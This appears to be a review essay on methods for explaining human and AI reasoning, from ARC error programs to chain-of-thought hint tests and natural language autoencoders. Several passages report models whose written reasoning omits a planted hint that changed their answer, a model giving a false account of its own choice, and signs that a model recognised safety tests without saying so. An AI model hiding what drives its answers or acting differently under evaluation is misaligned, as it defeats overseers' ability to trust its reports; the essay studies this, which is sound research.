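*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) introduces behaviour-conditioned symbolic synthesis, which writes a new program for each mistake. The paper applies this method to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The wrong answers came from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), an existing dataset in which 1,729 people attempted 800 puzzles online, with up to three tries at each.

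The method starts from a program that solves the puzzle correctly, written in a small language with 160 operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring an object. People had already written these programs for half of the puzzles, and a language model wrote most of the others. For each wrong answer, the method then takes four steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model, a version of Google's Gemini, reads the puzzle, the correct program and the wrong answer. It suggests replacements for at most two, four or eight lines of the program, five times at each limit.
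2. **Edit.** Ordinary code makes the replacements and deletes any lines that no longer affect the result.
3. **Run.** The code runs each edited program on the new grid.
4. **Keep or discard.** It keeps a program only if the output matches the person's answer. In grids of ten or more cells, up to two cells may differ.

In one puzzle with three examples, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The correct program finds the least common shape and colours it red, but the most frequent wrong answer colours a different shape red. An edited program reproduces that answer by picking the rightmost shape instead. This program gets the first two examples right and the third wrong. From this, an investigator can see that people may have made the mistake by noticing where the red shape was in the first two examples and not checking the third.

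The language model only makes guesses here. Whether a program stays depends on what it outputs, so fluent wording cannot save a bad one.

### How much the programs captured

LeGris and colleagues first removed answers that looked like slips or defaults, such as blank grids, copies of a grid on the screen and answers within two cells of the correct one. They then analysed 7,402 wrong attempts. The edited programs reproduced 49.1 per cent of these, or 42.7 per cent if every cell had to match.

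For comparison, the researchers tried every possible single-line change to the 400 human-written programs. These roughly 16 million edits reproduced 25.8 per cent of the wrong attempts on those puzzles, about half as many as the language model's edits did. The language model had an advantage because it could change up to eight lines. Even so, with only 15 guesses per answer, it found 89 per cent of the matching programs that the exhaustive search found.

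The programs that reproduced mistakes were also shorter than the correct ones. Because editing could only shorten a program, LeGris and colleagues ran a control in which the language model had to reproduce the correct answer. On the puzzles with human-written programs, the programs for wrong answers were 19.1 per cent shorter than the originals, and the control programs were 5.2 per cent shorter. The difference was 13.9 percentage points on these puzzles and 21.5 on the others. In one puzzle, the solver must try eight rotations and reflections to find the one that fits. Programs that applied a single fixed rotation or reflection reproduced two common wrong answers, and 14 lines of the correct program became unnecessary.

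LeGris and colleagues suggest that people settle for a simpler rule that seems good enough. This is plausible, but the control is not strict enough to show it. Removing almost any step from a correct program can make its answer wrong, so wrong answers might lead to shorter programs wherever they come from. A better control would use wrong answers that no person gave, such as the outputs of randomly altered programs.

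The researchers also applied the method to the mistakes of two language models that reason in words before answering. They ran one, GPT-OSS-120B, at three levels of reasoning effort. The table covers the 400 puzzles with human-written programs.

| Solver | Correct at the first attempt | Wrong attempts reproduced | Shortening beyond the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.4% | 13.9 points |
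| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 14.7 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 15.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 21.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 24.5 points |

People and machines failed on largely different puzzles, although they look alike in this table. LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human from machine errors using the edits that reproduced them. Given a human error and a machine error from the same puzzle, the classifiers ranked them correctly about two-thirds of the time. They did not do reliably better than chance when the machine errors came from the two most accurate configurations. Extra arithmetic was more typical of machines, and skipping a drawing or recolouring step was more typical of people.

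The method does not require taking a solver's point of view, so it can describe people and language models in the same terms. For the same reason, finding similar programs for both is weak evidence that they think alike.

### Two programs for one answer

The method found a median of two different programs for each wrong answer it could reproduce, and as many as 12 for some. In one case, the correct program looks up the least common colour in the grid. One edited version uses a fixed colour instead, and another also changes how the program selects an object. Both produce the person's answer, so the method keeps both. The data therefore underdetermine which program explains the answer, even though all the candidates are small changes to the same original.

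The puzzle with the red shape illustrates how easily one rule can be mistaken for another. LeGris and colleagues describe the program as choosing the rightmost shape, but when they discuss the mistake they say that the "top-right" object is red in the first two examples. The two rules would give different answers for a grid whose rightmost shape was at the bottom.

To see how often the method finds the right program, the researchers planted 148 errors by altering correct programs. With enough edits allowed, the method reproduced all but one of the resulting grids, but it recovered the exact planted program only 62 to 65 per cent of the time. In one task, single cells should grow into squares of a new colour, but the planted error leaves each centre its old colour. A program can produce this grid by recolouring only the background around each centre, which would mean the person misunderstood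 which cells to change, or by not filling in the middle of the square, which would mean they left out a step. Most of the planted errors took a single edit, and real mistakes often take several, so the method may recover people's actual rules less often than this.

A person may also have had the right rule and misapplied it. They could know that the odd shape should be red but misjudge which shape is odd. If they mistook the rightmost shape for the odd one, their grid would be the same as if their rule had been to recolour the rightmost shape. Removing answers within two cells of the correct one would not exclude this grid if recolouring a whole shape changed more cells than that. Every edited program represents the error as a wrong rule, so the candidates cannot include this explanation.

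People are supposed to have inferred their rules from the examples, yet the researchers estimate that 77.4 per cent of the reproduced attempts correspond to programs that fail on every example. Some people may have been badly confused, but the programs may also misrepresent the rules people used. The language model is given the wrong answer, and often the easiest way to reproduce it is to specify a fixed colour or position, even though the person might have worked it out from the grid. Such a program would fail on examples with other colours even if the person's rule worked on them. The most common type of error in the study, at 45.2 per cent, was using the wrong feature or value, which the researchers illustrate with a fixed colour used in place of an inferred one. They acknowledge that the tendencies of the language models that propose and classify the programs may have shaped these categories.

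LeGris and colleagues do not rank the surviving programs. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) describes a system that does something like this, weighting each candidate program by how probable it makes the data. For two programs A and B:

p(A | answer) / p(B | answer) = [p(answer | A) / p(answer | B)] × [p(A) / p(B)]

If both programs reproduce the answer exactly, each gives it a probability of 1, so the first ratio on the right is 1. The choice between them then depends entirely on how plausible each one was before seeing the answer. One could give shorter programs more weight by assuming that people prefer short rules, but the finding that people simplify would then partly follow from that assumption.

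Even the right program would not show how the person arrived at it. LeGris and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question to future work, but they found one hint. When a program fitted some of the examples but not others, it fitted the first example or examples on the screen about twice as often as the last. People may have formed a rule from the early examples and stopped, or they may have considered all the examples but checked their rule against only some. The puzzles' designers may also have put the simpler examples first, in which case a rule that ignores a later exception would fit the early ones regardless of how people arrived at it.

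### Adding what people say

Researchers can learn about the process by having people talk while they think. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 72 people who voiced their reasoning before each of 19 choices between risky options. A program called GeCCo had a language model write cognitive models of each person in two versions, one using only the choices and the other using the choices and the transcript. The researchers ran each version ten times per person and kept the model that best fitted ten choices the language model had not seen.

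They sorted the results into three main types by code structure. One type works out an overall value for each option before comparing them, another calculates the difference between two values directly, and the third applies if-then rules. With the transcripts, the model changed type for 69.4 per cent of participants and fitted the ten choices better for 59.7 per cent. The average improvement in fit was significant (p = 0.001).

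So for most participants, an investigator who had only the choices would have accepted a different type of model. Xie and colleagues conclude that speech helps to identify mechanisms that nobody can recover from behaviour alone. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they do not report how often the type changes when GeCCo runs again on the same choices. If it changed nearly as often, the transcripts would explain little of the difference. But that would strengthen the case against relying on choices alone, because the type of model would then depend partly on chance.

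Nor does a change of type always mean a change in psychology. Suppose a program gives the options values U_A and U_B. It can calculate the probability of choosing A from the difference or from the two values separately:

1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B)) = e^U_A / (e^U_A + e^U_B)

These are the same function, so a person's choices could never distinguish them. The person's own account might distinguish them, if it showed that they compared the prizes directly and never weighed up either option as a whole. But a language model given the phrase "I compared the two" may just write code that matches it.

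Thinking aloud could change the thinking it is supposed to reveal. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, tested this with a game in which players combine four numbers to make 24. They asked 640 people to think aloud and compared them with 60 who played without that instruction. Those who talked took about seven seconds longer per problem and solved 49 per cent of the problems, while the others solved 53 per cent, a difference just short of statistical significance. The same problems were hard for both groups, so talking seems to slow people down without changing much else. The method does not work for everyone, and the researchers had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant.

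The transcripts record the dead ends that a final answer leaves out. Wurgaft and colleagues used language models to turn the transcripts into maps of each player's search. These maps matched human coders' maps less closely than the coders' maps matched each other, but producing them took less than two hours, compared with an estimated 816 hours by hand.

### Models that could not be true

Some accounts that fit the data can be ruled out without asking anyone, because no person could have done what they describe. A model that predicts the commuter's route tonight from tomorrow's entry in her log might be very accurate, but she cannot have decided that way. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, built a system called DisCo that screens for such problems. A language model writes and revises cognitive models,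 and a component called the Validator rejects those that fail any of four checks:

| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The same inputs always give the same prediction | Random draws inside the model |
| The prediction does not use the choice it is predicting | Copying the answer |
| Scrambling later data leaves earlier predictions unchanged | Using the future |
| The code never counts backwards from the end of the data | Reading the last trial when predicting the first |

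A second component, the Cleaner, looks for parameters that rise and fall together across people or hardly vary between them. Investigators often treat a parameter as a trait, such as how fast someone learns, which they cannot do if two parameters measure the same thing. The language model merges or removes the redundant ones, and the simpler model replaces the original if it fits about as well.

Kwon and colleagues ran DisCo with and without these components on a planning task. They scored models by the Bayesian information criterion, which is related to the Akaike criterion and on which lower is again better. Starting from a simple learning model, DisCo averaged 221 with both components and 158 with neither. An investigator who looked only at the scores would have preferred the models accepted without screening, but 17.8 per cent of these used random draws and 2.5 per cent used the very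 choice they were predicting.

They also tested GeCCo, the program Xie and colleagues used, but with a different language model. On each of three tasks, two of GeCCo's five final models were invalid. Xie and colleagues report no comparable checks, so some of their models might have had similar faults.

Screening can remove impossible accounts, but several possible ones usually remain. One task has three options, and the best one changes every 15 trials. In the standard model of this task, people learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. DisCo produced a model with one learning rate in which people gradually forget the options they have not chosen. It also produced a model with one rate and no forgetting. The best runs that led to these two models scored almost the same, 70.3 and 70.6. The forgetting model makes the new prediction that the longer people have gone without choosing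 an option, the slower they will be to switch to it when it becomes the best. Kwon and colleagues have not yet tested this.

### From reproducing an answer to explaining it

A program that reproduces someone's wrong answer has explanatory value if it captures how they reached that answer. It shows what they did differently from a correct solver, and so why they gave this answer rather than the right one. Investigators can also run it on other grids to see how the person would have answered. Reproducing every cell of a large grid is much harder than predicting a choice between two products.

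But the program was written to fit an answer already known, and it has not predicted anything. Until it does, it is a hypothesis about the person, like Abel's guess that his neighbour lit the fire because he was cold. The comparison with the correct program may also mislead, because it describes a person's thinking as a damaged version of the right rule even if they never came close to that rule.

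Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, note that a model can fit human data well overall and still fail on the few comparisons an experiment was designed to make. They recommend testing models on those comparisons and on a wider range of related tasks. Some of the evidence for such tests already exists for ARC. H-ARC participants described their solution in words after their first attempt, before they knew whether it was right. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) assessed people's written rules separately from their answers. Such descriptions could help to choose between programs, as long as the language model had not seen them when it wrote the programs. The prompt LeGris and colleagues used has an optional space for them.

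H-ARC also recorded every action people took while building their answers, and *ARCTraj* (2025) records actions on whole objects, which are easier to interpret than changes to single cells. However, many people probably settle on a rule before they start to draw, so the order of their actions may reflect how they draw more than how they reason. Recording eye movements while people study the examples would better show whether someone ever looked at the third example.

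The most direct test would be to give people another grid to solve. A few ARC puzzles come with more than one, but participants saw only the first. For the puzzle with the red shape, a researcher could put an obviously odd shape on the left, an ordinary one at the top right, and another ordinary one lower down but slightly further to the right. People who choose the rightmost shape would colour the lower ordinary one red, and people who choose the shape nearest the top-right corner would colour the upper one. Those who knew the rule but misjudged the shapes the first time would probably colour the odd one.

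## Language models' accounts of their own behaviour

When people think aloud while making choices, researchers can compare what they say with what they choose. A language model can also give an account of its own behaviour, either by writing out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or by explaining an answer it has already given. Models that write out their steps get more questions right, and the text usually reads like good reasoning, but the answer may have depended on something other than the reasoning shown.

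### Planting a cause

When the commuter said she took the river road for the view, the way to test her account was to take the view away. Researchers usually test language models the other way round. They add a cause and see whether the model's account mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a simple version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
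2. Ask again, but begin with a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. The researchers choose the suggested answer at random from those the model did not give.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer.

In the usual test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as an answer suggested by a professor. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. If it doesn't, the model has left out something that apparently changed its answer. A few models would have switched after any change of wording, so the hint may not be responsible for every switch.

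Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added biases to the prompt, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers moved towards the bias, but their reasoning never mentioned it. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. How much this changed the answer varied greatly from task to task.

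Newer models learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two of these models with six types of hint. Young later used the same six types on 12 models with public parameters. The table shows the results for both of Chen and colleagues' models and the lowest and highest results among Young's 12.

| Model | Tested by | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
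|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |

The percentages cover only answers that the hint had changed, and they depend partly on who or what judges whether a passage acknowledges the hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models is much larger, so some models do seem to give far more complete accounts than others.

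Which text an investigator reads also matters. By a keyword count, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of cases, but the final answer did so in only 28.6 per cent. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. Another possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

A mention doesn't prove influence either. A model may settle on D for other reasons and bring up the professor only in a last check. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points to the opposite case, in which reasoning is faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a colleague asks the commuter whether she has considered the river road. She works out that it will be quicker tonight and takes it. If she explains the detour by the time saved, she leaves out the colleague but gives the reason that decided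 her choice. A hint could likewise draw a model's attention to a good argument for D.

*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes telling such cases apart by restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning and seeing how the spread of final answers changes. The hint might cause one obvious error, or it might introduce a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. If the bias is slight enough, an investigator could check every sentence and find nothing wrong.

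A hint's influence may also be detectable before the model has written anything. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity recorded before the first word of reasoning. The classifiers were as good at predicting the use of a hint as a language model that had read the whole chain of thought. The written reasoning may still affect the answer, since an early state can predict which way the later steps will go.

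### Predicting the next answer

In a hint test, the researchers know the cause because they planted it. In ordinary use nobody does, and an investigator wants the explanation to help with new cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested 18 models on how well their explanations let others predict them. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model sees that answer and a new patient who differs in at most two respects, and guesses what the first model will answer. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removes:

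gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent, the gain is 25 per cent.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11 to 36.5 per cent across models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded. Averaged over the models, the gains were highest for predicting diabetes (42.8 per cent) and lowest for moral dilemmas about driverless cars (6 per cent). Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer twice. But someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8 per cent, while its explanations achieved 35.6 per cent.

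In roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predicting models guessed wrong after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that when the numbers were equal it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, although a reader who believed its explanation would have expected it to drive on again.

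The test is better at detecting false accounts, such as GPT-5.2's, than at confirming faithful ones. A high gain would not prove an explanation faithful, because rival accounts can predict equally well, as the two theories of the commuter did.

People gained much less from the explanations than the predicting models did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to follow-up questions. When the participants also saw GPT-4's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 15 more correct guesses in 700. They had already guessed once without the explanations, so some of this gain may have come from taking a second look.

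So people felt they understood GPT-4 far better but were hardly any better at predicting it, as one would expect from research on illusions of understanding. Hong and Roth describe cases where someone gave up a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the next answer. Language models given the same task improved by 15 to 30 percentage points on average. On questions that both answered, a language model's guesses matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time. Results from machine readers, such as Mayne and colleagues', may therefore overstate what a human investigator would learn.

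### Whether a model has inside knowledge

If a model introspects, its explanation of its own answer should contain information that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's |
|---|---|---|
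| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations were better than an outside model's, even when the outside model was stronger. But the outside model's explanations were about 90% as good, so most of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

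Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to privileged self-knowledge. A simpler reading is that the training that shapes a model's answers also shapes what it writes about them. A model that gives great weight to cholesterol may also tend to write about cholesterol, without any access to how it judged this particular patient. Similarly, someone brought up to distrust debt could use what she knows of her upbringing to explain correctly why she turned down a loan. In some trials, the model also wrote its explanation before its answer, so the explanation could have influenced the answer.

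Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives by adding a pattern of numbers associated with some concept to the model's internal activity and asking the model what it notices. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Lindsey that models can sometimes name the concept. A correct report is good evidence of access to an internal state, because nothing in the text reveals the concept. It does not show that the model can accurately explain why it chose an answer. Models may also be unable to report some of their own states. For example, a model with a planted backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, may be unable to state the trigger even when researchers can detect it by other means.

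People don't reliably do well on such tests either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers secretly swapped the photographs, and many participants then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. People seem to explain themselves partly by observing and partly by guessing. A later study found that such reports draw on both real internal evidence and the misleading feedback, and that the feedback has more effect when the evidence is weak.

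Training can make a model better at predicting its own behaviour, whether or not it introspects. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, edits the prompt and counts how often the behaviour recurs. One model, Gemma-3-27B, misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code produced a random number from two quantities named "max" and "min", but "max" was not the highest number it could produce. When the system renamed the quantities "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 attempts.

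Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of such results to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved on new kinds of prompt and on hint tests, which they had not trained on. But training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. The researchers do not conclude that the models introspected, and the results do not require it, since a model could learn from the examples what generally influences models like itself.

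### Putting internal activity into words

Instead of asking a model about itself, researchers can try to translate its internal activity. As a model reads a text, each of its layers turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, developed the natural language autoencoder to describe activations in English. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study, and works like this:

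1. **Record.** Take the activation at one point in the text, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. **Describe.** Feed the activation to the first copy in place of a word. It writes four or five short passages about it.
3. **Rebuild.** Give only those passages to the second copy, which tries to produce the original list of numbers.
4. **Compare.** Measure how far the rebuilt list is from the original, and adjust both copies to bring the two closer.

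If h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation, the score is:

share recovered = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

The bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 3 and 1, the rebuilt version was 2 and 1, and the average was 1 and 0. The squared distance from the activation would be 1 for the rebuilt version and 5 for the average, so the share recovered would be 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A score of 0 means the description was no more useful than always guessing the average.

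For three Claude models, the autoencoders' reconstruction scores were between 0.6 and 0.8. The missing information was lost either in the translation or in the conversion back. The score counts errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction, so even a small loss could affect what the model does next.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the work, reports that the descriptions became more informative as the rebuilding improved, although the score does not require this. To get readable English, the researchers first had another Claude model summarise many texts as if guessing what a language model would be thinking, and trained both copies on these guesses. They also penalised the describing copy for drifting from that style. In some early runs without the initial training, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the rebuilding got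 better, so the second copy could evidently use words that no person could understand.

In the final version, the researchers found little sign of a private code. When they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the passages or translated them into French, the rebuilding got only slightly worse. So the second copy mostly relies on the ordinary meaning of the words, though these tests don't show whether the descriptions are true.

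### Why a false description can rebuild well

The descriptions have given researchers useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions kept referring to a Russian speaker long before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In another case, the model was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the previous line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activity. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

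But the descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was given. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64 per cent of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 28 per cent of its claims about named things and 24 per cent of its claims about details were. An investigator can check such claims against the text, but has no similar check for claims about what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and testing any conclusion by another method.

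Šekrst and Geld explain why the score does not protect against false claims of this kind. They imagine a description with two claims, that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first claim may be enough to pick out the activation. If so, the activation can be rebuilt just as well without the second claim, or with a false claim in similar wording in its place. They compare the description to one that lets the police pick a suspect out of a line-up but does not establish what the suspect did on the night in question.

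*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an extreme case of this. The researchers trained an autoencoder for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. It recovered 0.68 of the variation, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained one, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. One reason seems to be that even the false descriptions quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the passage about the last word contains most of the information the second copy needs. The result may not fully apply to larger models. Even the normally trained autoencoder finished training with only 7.6 per cent of its claims plausible.

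Researchers get better evidence when they change the model's activity and watch its behaviour, as they did with the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld's standard for a good test is an earlier experiment in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found internal activity that seemed to stand for Texas, replaced it with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the activity had not stood for the state, the answer should not have changed in that way. Šekrst and Geld propose testing a sample of each autoencoder's explanatory claims like this, and keeping explanatory claims separate from claims that only identify the activation.

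Such tests have limits when the claim is about a belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined whether Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests as tests without saying so. On ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested that it did recognise them in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested. These signs became more common when the researchers pushed the model's activity towards the idea of being tested, and tended to become rarer when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they point out that a state registering artificial wording would behave the same way, so calling it a belief about being tested goes beyond the evidence.

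Other results are more favourable. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did arithmetic on activations (the classic example is "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which should come out near "queen"). The descriptions mostly named the intended result and rarely mentioned the subtracted word, so they do follow meaningful changes in the activations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sets a harder test, using facts that could help a model predict the next word but that it was probably never trained to state. Researchers know the right answers for these facts, as they never do for a belief. Examples include a blogger's age and the native language of someone writing in English.

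In the most relevant test for explaining behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change it. Access to an autoencoder's descriptions did not improve its predictions, and neither did two other tools that read activations. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the thing to be edited and the behaviour, but they presented one as the cause of the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that made a difference. An investigator who learns that a model has the parameter names and a range of numbers "in mind" must still guess whether the names produced the mistake. The same kind of tool had earlier helped an automated investigator explain a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour, so descriptions may be more helpful for finding a hidden theme than for working out what depends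 on what.

### Distinctions without a human concept

An autoencoder of this kind always answers in English, even if English has no suitable words. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, propose that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. If M is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H is the set of those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, the xeno-representations are what remains:

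X = M \ H

This is a stronger idea than a model having thoughts it does not report. A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested would belong in H, because people can understand it once they hear of it.

Pierucci and colleagues separate finding such a state from interpreting it. To find one, researchers would look for a pattern of activity that recurs across many contexts, strengthen or suppress it, and compare the effects with those of random changes of the same size. They would ask for an interpretation only afterwards. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a pattern that becomes active during certain mathematical proofs, musical passages and social encounters. Strengthening it changes the model's choice of words and its plans, and suppressing it removes those effects. Researchers could number, locate and control the pattern without being able to say what the proofs, music and social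 encounters have in common.

Such knowledge would explain something about the model's behaviour, because an investigator could correctly say what the model would have done if the pattern had been weaker. But they could not tell whether a new prompt would activate the pattern without running the model. De Regt considers a theory intelligible if scientists can see its consequences without exact calculation, and by that criterion the explanation would be only partly intelligible.

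Pierucci and colleagues invented the pattern in this example and the others they use to illustrate the idea. They argue that the lack of real cases is unsurprising, because most methods start from a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and search for activity that matches it. Researchers who search this way will mostly find what they can already name. This is a fair reason not to treat the lack of cases as strong evidence against the hypothesis, but it isn't evidence for the hypothesis. Pierucci and colleagues also accept that terms like "self-preserving" can describe a model's behaviour well, as someone taking the intentional stance would expect. They doubt only that the activity behind the behaviour divides into the same categories.

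It is harder to show that people lack an adequate concept and have not merely failed to think of one. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) counts something as a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, the set of human concepts changes over time, and a hundred years ago it did not include "smartphone". If researchers learned to recognise the pattern in proofs and music, named it and taught it to their students, it would become a human concept. Many xeno-representations might therefore stop being xeno-representations once someone had studied them properly.

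### What the counting argument proves

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. It treats the numbers in an activation as having unlimited precision, so that there are infinitely many possible states:

1. A property of the states is any set of them. "The refusal pattern is strong", for example, picks out one set.
2. By a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor, there are always more sets of states than states. If there are infinitely many states, the sets are too numerous to put in a numbered list.
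3. A description is a finite string of symbols, and all such strings can go in a numbered list.
4. So some properties have no finite description.

This argument is valid, but it proves nothing about what a model uses. The same argument applies to the commuter. If the delay on the bridge can be any number of minutes, however finely measured, there are more sets of delays than descriptions, so some sets cannot be described. But nobody would conclude that she chooses her route by one of those sets.

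Pierucci and colleagues largely anticipate this objection. They write that most of these sets are arbitrary cuts through the space, that a representation has to play a stable part in the model's calculations, and that only experiments can show whether any xeno-representations exist.

They also address the fact that a real machine has finitely many states. A machine with N states has 2^N properties, and anyone could in principle describe each property by listing the states that have it. Properties then no longer outnumber descriptions, but most of the descriptions would be far too long to use. An activation of three on-off numbers has eight states and 256 properties. An activation of 4,096 numbers with 16 binary digits each has 2^65,536 states, and a complete list for a typical property would need about that many binary digits. The reply is correct, but it weakens their abstract's claim to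 "show" that a model's possible distinctions outnumber those within reach of finite human descriptions. For a real machine, this holds only if "within reach" means having a description short enough for somebody to use.

Even the weaker version has little bearing on the distinctions that matter, which are the ones a model uses. A model makes these distinctions with its own program and parameters, and Pierucci and colleagues count computer code as a description. A model with eight billion parameters of 16 digits each takes up about 128 billion digits, which is far too long for a person to read but tiny compared with 2^65,536. The distinctions a model uses are therefore among the rare ones with a comparatively short description.

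A short description can be exact without giving people a concept. For example, "The 212th number is larger than the 3,007th" describes a set of states exactly, but nobody would know what it meant. Counting descriptions therefore cannot settle whether people lack a concept.

The teaching experiments suggest a more direct test. Researchers could take a pattern whose effects on a model they had already confirmed, show people many prompts that do and do not activate it, and ask them to sort new ones. If people learned to do this, they would have begun to form a concept of the pattern, even if they had no word for it. The hypothesis would look much stronger if people still failed after long practice and with every description anyone could devise, while the pattern kept affecting the model in the same way.

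## Whether current language models lack shared reasoning

Metagol, the program that produced the rules used in the teaching experiments, had no model of anyone's mind. Language models, by contrast, have learned from an enormous amount of writing in which people explain, excuse and criticise one another, and they may have picked up some human reasoning from it. They could have only some of its three components.

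### Taking another person's point of view

Psychologists often test this ability with stories about false beliefs. In the classic story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Anyone who follows Sally's point of view will say that she expects to find the marble in the basket. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the early dispute over such tests. Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved about as many newly written stories as six-year-olds do, while Ullman showed that small changes to the stories made GPT-3.5 fail. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives one of Ullman's examples, in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The bag is transparent, but the model put the probability that Sam would believe the label at 95 per cent.

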